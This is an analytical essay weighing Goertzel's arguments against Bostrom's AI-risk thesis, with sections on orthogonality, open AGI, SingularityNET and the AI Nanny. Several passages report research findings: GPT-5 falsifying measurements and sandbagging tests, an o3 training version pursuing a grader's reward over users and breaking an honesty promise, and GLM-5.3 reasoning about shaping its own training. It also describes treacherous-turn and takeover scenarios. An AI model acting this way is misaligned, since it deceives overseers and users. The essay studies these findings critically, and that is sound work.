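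Goertzel has a better argument about competition. If system A can build any successor it likes, while system B will build only successors that continue its own identity, A has more designs to choose from, so its successors will probably win. The winners of a struggle among AGIs might therefore care little about preserving themselves or their goals. This somewhat weakens Omohundro's claim that nearly every superintelligence would want to survive. It gives people little reason to feel safer, though, because the winners would be systems "simply concerned with creating the most powerful successor systems", and power takes resources that people also need.

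### Treacherous turns and perverse instantiation

In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI "behaves cooperatively" while it is weak, "increasingly so, as it gets smarter", and strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel grants that nobody can rule this out but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests studying AIs below human level to find out when they turn on people and whether a good relationship with their creators makes them less likely to do so.

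Researchers now run roughly this kind of experiment. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the safety laboratory Apollo Research describes GPT-5 giving auditors falsified measurements and deliberately underperforming in tests to avoid losing capabilities. GPT-5 deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3, and the goals in its instructions strongly affected its behavior. These findings begin to answer Goertzel's question about conditions.

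Good results from such tests are harder to interpret than bad ones. If an AI cooperates because it is weak, its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do when strong. Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI found that by the end of one stage of training, a model's reasoning about its situation had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

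Perverse instantiation means satisfying the letter of a goal in a ruinous way. Bostrom imagines an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If told to do it without interfering with their facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Goertzel accepts Yudkowsky's phrase "value is fragile", at least in the sense that a short summary of what people want carries its proper meaning only among people, although in 2010 he had called human values robust. But he thinks the problem refutes only "certain simplistic approaches", in which programmers give the AI an explicit goal to maximise. In his view, an AI that absorbed its values by dealing with people would avoid this form of the problem, but it "could still learn the wrong lessons".

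Language models are a reasonable test because nobody writes their goals out as a formula. In one transcript from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a training version of o3 for an odd number, but the prompt also contains data showing that an automatic grader will reward even ones. The model disregards the user and tries to satisfy the grader. This shows that a system can pursue a goal too literally without anyone having programmed the goal in, but the researchers picked the transcript because it was striking, so it does not show how common the behaviour is.

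### From possible to probable

Goertzel's broadest criticism is that Bostrom treats a possible catastrophe as a likely one, the same criticism he made of SIAI in 2010. He concedes that the book never says outright that AGI built by ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone. His evidence is mostly what Bostrom emphasizes. Bostrom titles a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" but has no matching chapter on utopia. In a passage on fast takeoff, Bostrom warns that people may notice nothing before "the game is already lost", but doesn't mention that the new superintelligence might be kind or might leave.

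The wording Goertzel quotes supports his concession more than his charge. Orthogonality is a claim about what could happen "in principle". In the convergence thesis, "likely" describes the means an AI would use, not extinction. "Default" is weaker than a forecast, because it describes what happens if nobody solves the problem. On this evidence, Bostrom stresses bad outcomes heavily but leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. Early in the essay, however, Goertzel attributes that conclusion to Bostrom, reporting that he thinks superintelligence is "very likely" to end terribly unless people meet extremely particular conditions.

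As with the Scary Idea, different invented figures can give very different results. If AGI's descendants are indifferent to people with probability 0.1, and indifference is fatal with probability 0.5, the risk is 5%. If both probabilities are 0.9, it is 81%. Goertzel says only that the odds of advanced AGI killing everyone are "not that high". But someone who partly agrees with tenet 5 could hardly put the probability of indifference as low as 0.1. If both probabilities are 0.5, the risk is 25%.

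Even a 5% risk of killing more than eight billion people amounts to over 400 million expected deaths. That would justify spending heavily on safety research and demanding strong evidence before anyone switches such a system on. Whether it would justify delay depends on what else happens in the meantime. Goertzel argues that AGI could protect people from other dangers, such as terrorists with engineered pathogens, and that Bostrom gives this too little weight. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a delay cuts the risk from AGI from 5% to 3%. People would be safer overall only if the delay added less than two percentage points of risk from pathogens.

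This is one of the better points in the essay, but it depends on estimates of both risks, and Goertzel's rest on intuition as much as Bostrom's do. He admits that he can't prove his intuition that pursuing AGI will do more good than harm, and says that nobody can prove the opposite.

### Open-ended intelligence and the "stupid" goal

Goertzel thinks the debate starts from a mistaken picture of intelligence. He takes his alternative from Weinbaum and Veitas's *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015). They begin with the definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments. The agent observes, acts and collects rewards. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this definition takes the agent, its surroundings and its goal as given. An agent with a goal already has a problem to solve, and they think general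 intelligence starts earlier, with the forming of problems. They also argue that no universal goal could cover everything, because any action that served one part of it would work against another.

They call this earlier process open-ended intelligence. In it, many different interacting parts gradually coordinate until they form a new individual with its own perspective and therefore its own goals. Their examples include evolution, brain development, beehives and human societies. Goals can also take shape between individuals, as when two agents meet without knowing what the other wants and settle what they want as they interact.

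Goertzel uses this against the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. A growing child gets better at pursuing its existing aims and also becomes interested in different things. An AGI permanently fixed on its first goal "is not going to develop" in this sense, so he doubts that it could become a superintelligence. Even OpenCog, which he calls far more goal-driven than any human, is guided by its formal goals rather than strictly driven by them.

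The theory is a plausible account of how minds come to have goals, but it doesn't rule out a mind that acquires a goal and then keeps it. Weinbaum and Veitas say that their concept "precedes and complements" the usual one, which leaves room for powerful systems that pursue fixed goals. An AGI that stops wanting to make paperclips could also stop caring about people. Open-ended evolution can be bad for existing species, as in Goertzel's own example of it, the replacement of dinosaurs by mammals.

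Goertzel had made part of this argument to Muehlhauser in 2012, using Mickey Mouse as his example instead of paperclips. He said that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser asked whether Goertzel meant stupid according to his own goals, and added "But of course." Both men had defined intelligence as skill at achieving goals, and by that definition a machine that achieved this one would be very intelligent. Goertzel answered that the definition was provisional and that the smartest beings of the next century would probably think Muehlhauser's point was rubbish.

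Muehlhauser then dropped the word "stupid" and asked whether such a machine would decide to change its goal. He thought it would not, for reasons Omohundro had given. A machine that considers becoming an art lover will judge the change by its present goal, foresee fewer Mickey Mouses, and decline. Goertzel replied that perhaps no real machine would work like this. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would run partly on other processes, which might make it drift from some goals without deciding to. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this and said Muehlhauser had none for the opposite view.

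Goertzel roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system, free to interact with the universe and revise its own goals, would be very unlikely to end up with. This definition does not depend on human taste, but it might also count goals people care about as stupid. It gives no reason to expect that such a system would end up wanting to keep humans alive, and if that outcome were very unlikely, keeping humans alive would be a stupid goal too.

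### Is the danger confined to machines that maximise reward?

Goertzel concludes in the essay that Bostrom and Yudkowsky mistake the dangers of reward-maximising AI for dangers of AI in general. But developers train today's leading models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Models trained this way do not necessarily pursue reward, since a model can learn to do what scores well without any notion of a grader. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to find out whether some models do learn to seek the grader's approval.

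The difficulty is that a model trying to please users and one trying to please the grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore planted false beliefs that drove the two apart. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers, in which the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the users liked, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. For a given style, the basic measure is

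gap = (share of programs in that style when the grader likes it and users don't) − (share when users like it and the grader doesn't).

If the shares were 70% and 30%, for example, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right target for all three.

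They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, and breaking the promise would let it finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference between its two rates came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

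These versions had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others, and the researchers could not rule out that something in the documents favoured one side. Still, Højmark and colleagues give fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards the kind of mind Goertzel considers dangerous. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits spread, and may eventually supply some of the numbers Goertzel found missing in Bostrom.

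Given what the leading laboratories are building, Goertzel's claim reads more like a warning about their methods than a reassurance. He could answer that such models will never become AGI, but his reassurance would then depend on that forecast rather than on his theory of intelligence.

There is also new evidence about whether AIs try to protect their goals, an idea Goertzel had attributed to projection. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe reading transcripts from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3 and noticing that it occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might shape future models. For instance, it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and factored this into its decisions. The tests did not mention training. Højmark and Newman guess that the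 habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes it describing resistance to shutdown as a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". Goertzel could fairly cite this benign motive in support of his view. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over, which is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. The transcripts show that a model can think this way, but they are weaker evidence that most AIs would, since GLM-5.3 may have picked up the idea from human writing about AI.

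### Do language models link intelligence to values?

In his 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel added that language models had already shown that intelligence and values "aren't orthogonal". He accepted that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have arbitrarily stupid values, but said that in practice certain kinds of mind develop certain kinds of value. As examples, he said that mammals are both more intelligent and warmer than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals do. He also found it hopeful that training can change how language models behave.

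Mammals may have evolved emotional warmth because they feed and protect their young, rather than as a by-product of intelligence. An AGI would have no such history, which weakens the comparison with animals. The point about training counts against Goertzel. If developers can change a model's values while leaving its abilities much the same, then values and abilities can vary separately, which is roughly what Bostrom claimed.

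The three models that Højmark and colleagues trained are a small example. All three started as the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, but one ended up following the preferences of the grader, one those of users and one those of OpenAI's leadership. The researchers also found that a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. These are mostly preferences about coding style, which are far from a superintelligence's final goals. But o3's training supports the same point, because the grader's influence grew during a stage meant to make the model more capable.

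Goertzel has a stronger argument if he claims only that language models learn many human values from human writing, as the GLM-5.3 transcripts suggest. Those values would be a decent starting point for an AGI. However, they would come from the text and methods its developers used to train it, and making it more intelligent would not by itself improve them.

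## What does he want done instead of slowing AGI development?

If an AGI gets its values from the people and methods that shape it, much depends on who those people are. Goertzel wants a large and varied group. He wants volunteers, universities and small companies to build AGI in public, share ownership of it and give it useful work to learn from. He thinks his opponents would leave AGI development to a small, select group.

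### The charge of vanguardism

In the 2015 essay, Goertzel calls this attitude "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that safe superintelligence is so hard to build that the world can trust only a small, exceptionally rational group with the task. As he remembers it, SIAI's informal plan in its early years was to gather brilliant people to create a Friendly AI in secret and save the world.

Goertzel's main evidence against Bostrom comes from two passages in *Superintelligence*. In one, Bostrom says an international project would have to be "an extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise" rather than an open academic collaboration. Its scientists might have to live in isolation, with a single vetted channel to the outside world. In the other, he imagines all of humanity, perhaps through the UN General Assembly, sponsoring a project that employs "only a single scientist". Goertzel asks who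 that scientist would be and suggests Yudkowsky.

The passages support only half of the charge. Bostrom would let very few people do the work, but he also says that many people "would have a say in the project's aims". Voters can decide where a bridge should go without designing it. Goertzel quotes Bostrom's sentence but doesn't address the difference between doing the work and choosing its aims. Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian technology writer whom Goertzel also quotes, has a better objection. He says that whoever has "guns and money" would control the few. A vote in the General Assembly would give ordinary people little control over isolated scientists whose work they could not check.

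Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how people will learn to make AI safe. Bostrom expects trial and error to contribute little, and thinks progress may depend on "extreme levels of intellectual performance". If he is right, opening the work to everyone adds few people who can help and many who can do harm. Goertzel expects researchers to learn mostly by experimenting with early systems, in which case secrecy excludes most of the people who could help. Researchers have learned a good deal from experiments on today's models, such as Apollo Research's tests for deception. This supports Goertzel's view, though those models are much weaker than the systems Bostrom had in mind.

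Vanguardism no longer describes MIRI well. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) himself lists MIRI among the groups that want work on AI to stop indefinitely. If it stopped, no elite would be building AI, though somebody powerful would still have to enforce the stop.

### Precaution and "proaction"

Goertzel's guiding rule is the proactionary principle of Max More, a founding philosopher of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. The principle starts from people's freedom to innovate. Under it, anyone proposing a restriction should judge the risk by the available science rather than popular fears, consider the restriction's drawbacks, including the benefits people would miss, and keep the restriction in proportion to "the probability and magnitude of impacts". More contrasts this with the precautionary principle,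 under which a plausible risk is enough to justify protective limits until stronger evidence removes the worry.

In his lectures, Goertzel imagines "Joe Caveman" warning his friends that farming could kill everybody. Joe may have been right that it was possible, but people took up farming anyway and benefited. However, farming spread over thousands of years, and one group's failure did not destroy the others, whereas a failed superintelligence might destroy everyone. Because More's proactionary principle takes account of the size of a danger, a large enough one could justify strict limits, and Goertzel admits that Bostrom could argue this. The choice of principle therefore settles less than Goertzel suggests, and the disagreement still depends on the probability of disaster, which neither man can calculate.

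### Why he expects a ban to fail

He also has practical objections to restriction, which he set out with his OpenCog collaborator Joel Pitt in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They divide the future at an "AGI Sputnik moment", when some achievement makes it obvious to the public and governments that useful human-level AGI is coming.

Before that moment, they argue, no law could separate ordinary AI from early AGI. They ask how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise such tests and reached no definite conclusion. After that moment, the benefits would be so obvious that not every country would give them up. Diplomacy would move more slowly than the technology, and a country that cheated would be hard to catch, because AGI research,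 unlike a nuclear test, produces no blast to detect. A failed ban could push the work towards "rogue nations" and make the first AGI less likely to come from people who cared about ethics.

Events in September 2026 partly bear this out. Goertzel reports that when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to slow down, the White House pushed back and Beijing denounced the idea as a "Cold War playbook". But defining what to ban looks easier than it did in 2012. Regulators could measure computing power instead of judging intelligence, because the leading laboratories train their models in data centres too large to hide. If Goertzel's Hyperon reached AGI on ordinary computers, it would be harder to detect this way, and a ban would be harder to enforce.

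### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt do not think anyone can guarantee a Friendly AGI, and their nine proposals aim only to make one more likely than not. Several concern teaching. Goertzel and Pitt planned for a human player to teach an OpenCog character in a virtual world. The character acts, the teacher praises or scolds it and explains why, and the character stores the episode to compare with later situations. It also watches how the teacher treats other people. It gets abstract lessons about justice only after it has learned practical things such as sharing.

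The character's goals would at first incline it to seek the teacher's approval. This partly answers the LessWrong commenter who pointed out that children are born wanting approval and machines are not. But a system that wants approval may learn to win it by deceit, and the experiments on o3 suggest that training can teach a model to satisfy its grader against the user's interests. Goertzel and Pitt were also some way from trying their full plan. Their existing characters had motives such as keeping up their energy and seeking company, and the two men acknowledge that they did not choose these motives to promote friendliness.

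They recommend giving the system a few stable "top goals" from which it derives smaller ones. Each top goal would be linked to a network of related concepts that would still push the system in much the same direction if someone deleted the goal. Three years later Goertzel wrote that superintelligent AGIs would probably leave their explicit goals behind as they modified themselves. If so, stable goals can protect people only in the early stages.

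Somebody also has to decide which values go into the top goals. Yudkowsky had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Goertzel and Pitt would rather have people do this themselves, through "coherent blended volition". They model this on a method that negotiators used to help end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. People with opposed views explore possible futures together in detail until they find a new position, rather than an average of their views, that preserves enough of what each side considers essential. Doing this for the whole of humanity would require online tools very different from Twitter, and Goertzel and Pitt admit that building them in time would be a challenge.

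They also want a community of AGIs with broadly similar ethics that could inspect one another's thinking and correct any member that went wrong. They concede that this would not protect against a member that suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest and changed its values in the process. To make that less likely, they would have each AGI consult people and other AGIs while it improves itself.

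Their last proposal is to develop advanced AGI "sooner not later". The same design would run faster on computers ten years from now, so starting early gives people more time to study each stage. This argument was reasonable in 2012, because they could say that practical work was in no danger of overtaking ethical theory. It is much weaker in 2026, when computing power is abundant and Goertzel thinks AGI is near.

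By 2025 Goertzel was putting more weight on what an AGI does while it learns. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he recommended that it work in education, healthcare and science rather than maximise a company's profit or a military's success. An AGI that spends its early years helping patients would at least see many examples of care. But this helps only if the people running the AGI also reward the right things. A hospital might reward it for discharging patients quickly, and it could learn to do that without learning to care about them.

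### Who else can use the code?

Goertzel says open development would let people with bad intentions copy his code in private and use it to build "killer robots or evil superintelligence". But he expects a public project to draw on the technical and moral insight of the whole world. Goertzel and Pitt cite the programmers' saying that with enough people looking, every bug is easy to find. They add that secrecy is poor protection, since outsiders can seize a closed project, its leaders can go bad, and a member can defect.

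In 2012 they were somewhat reassured that terrorists made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print. They thought the reason was social, since people who join such groups seldom have the skill to turn published science into working machines. AI weakens that protection because it can supply the skill.

Criminal hacking is a milder form of the same problem. If an attacker runs an open model on private computers, no supplier can notice the misuse and cut off access. Closing the open models would not stop every attacker, since one could still use a closed model through a stolen account.

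Companies can also limit the damage from hacking by patching their software against known kinds of attack. But nobody can patch a human body against an engineered virus in the same way, or recall an AGI's code once thousands of people have copied it. Open release seems defensible for systems if people can repair the damage from their worst misuse, but much harder to defend for the human-level AGI Goertzel hopes to build.

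### Can a network own an AGI?

Goertzel relies on SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI that he launched in 2017, to determine who runs an AI system and who profits from it, since publishing the code does not settle either. A developer can offer a program there, such as one that translates text, and a customer or another program can pay for it with the network's cryptocurrency token. In 2024 SingularityNET joined two similar projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, which set out to merge their tokens into one. Ocean Protocol left in October 2025.

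Goertzel argues that when "thousands or millions of diverse stakeholders" build and govern an AGI, it is far less likely to have narrow, destructive goals. He calls this technically safer as well as fairer, and compares it to open-source software. The comparison holds for faults that a reader can find in the code, but less well for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. Wide ownership also does nothing by itself to prevent an AGI from developing a goal that none of its owners intended.

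A few people can control a network even if its computers are spread around the world. Suppose a million people hold a token, each token carries one vote, and 50 of the holders own 51% of the supply. Those 50 can outvote the other 999,950. Goertzel's 2025 post gives no figures on who holds the tokens or how many people vote, so it offers no evidence that the network has achieved its aim of spreading control. Although he opposes concentrated power, he has a great deal of influence himself as leader of the network's foundation and its sister organisations. Dissatisfied developers can take the open code and start again without him, but people with worse motives can also use it.

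### The AI Nanny

Goertzel's past proposal to put a single machine in charge of the world is therefore surprising. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AGI that is as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. It would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work. Its programming would strongly discourage it from changing its goals, rapidly becoming more intelligent, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Until then, people would work out what kind of singularity they wanted.

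He argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with less and less skill, and that human institutions cannot watch them all. He thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to launch a good singularity. In the more cautious academic version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) presents the Nanny as one plausible reason why a singularity might not happen in the next few centuries.

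Goertzel acknowledged that the Nanny conflicts with his own politics. He wrote that he hates bosses and bureaucracies and that a large part of his personality rebels against the idea, but he compared the Nanny to government, which he also dislikes but thinks necessary. He granted that the Nanny would "sort of" need a world government. Either the most powerful states would have to cooperate far more closely than they do, or one party would have to install the Nanny without asking anyone else.

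The conflict is sharper in the 2015 essay. Goertzel dismisses halting all advanced technology partly because it would need a global police state, but concedes that the Nanny would itself be "a kind of 'police state'", though a compassionate one. He also hopes that open development will produce a balanced field of several AGIs, whereas a Nanny works only if nothing can rival it. A decentralised community could conceivably build a Nanny and vote it into power, but Goertzel and Pitt ask how one could come to power ethically and give no answer. They also foresee a second team using its own copy of the same open code to reach a singularity first.

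The proposal also faces a technical objection. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had replied to a similar complaint that the hardest of those problems is keeping an AI's goals intact while it makes itself vastly more intelligent, and that the Nanny would not increase its intelligence in this way. That is a fair reply about keeping goals stable, but it leaves the problem of stating them correctly, for which he admits there is no perfect solution. A mistake would be hard to undo, since people would have about as much power over the Nanny as apes have over people.

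He also had to explain why the Nanny would not adopt new goals, and he answered that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to change them. A year later, Muehlhauser made nearly the same argument to him about the machine obsessed with Mickey Mouse, and Goertzel resisted it.

### His reply to Amodei

Goertzel does not object to delay in itself, since with the Nanny he was willing to consider two centuries of it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for much less. He wanted developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could catch up. He expected that progress would still seem fast. The risks he named were loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He did not want to stop building AI, because he thought stopping would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

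Replying two days later, Goertzel agreed that developers are proceeding without adequate care and that there are "real risks". He also accepted that this warning came from practical people who work on real AI systems, whereas he blamed earlier warnings on ideologues. But he thought their sincere worry was "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with elitism.

Goertzel argues that evolution gave people both selfish and cooperative drives, which suited small bands whose members all knew one another. In a large society the two conflict more often, and people hide the conflict from themselves with flattering stories about their motives. He applies this explanation to Amodei, to the rivalry between the United States and China, and to some extent to himself. Including himself is candid, but the theory cannot show that Amodei is wrong about the pace of AI, because it applies equally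 to people who want to go faster.

The next day he discussed a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Goertzel argued that the resignation was part of a media strategy by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can and focuses heavily on AI risk. He granted that the man's fear "seems heartfelt". Even if the rest of Goertzel's account is right, it explains how the researcher came to his view without showing whether that view is true.

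Karpf (2026) makes the charge of self-interest more concretely. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, while preparing to sell shares to the public and speaking of a $30 trillion market. Karpf asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, but he blames the danger on a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investors. Goertzel's remedy would not end that race and could add more competitors.

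Goertzel also has a stake, because his organisations will prosper only if developers and investors choose open, decentralised AGI. Neither man's interest refutes his argument, but both are good reasons for outsiders to check the claims. Goertzel and Amodei are closer on pace than the tone of Goertzel's reply suggests. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt wrote that progress should ideally be slow enough for people to re-examine their ideas and designs at each stage, and Amodei was asking for much the same thing. Goertzel still objects to who would be in charge, since he fears that alarm about AGI will drive the work underground or lead to rules that favour a small elite. Independent public regulators could meet part of that objection, but he has long doubted that governments can do the job.
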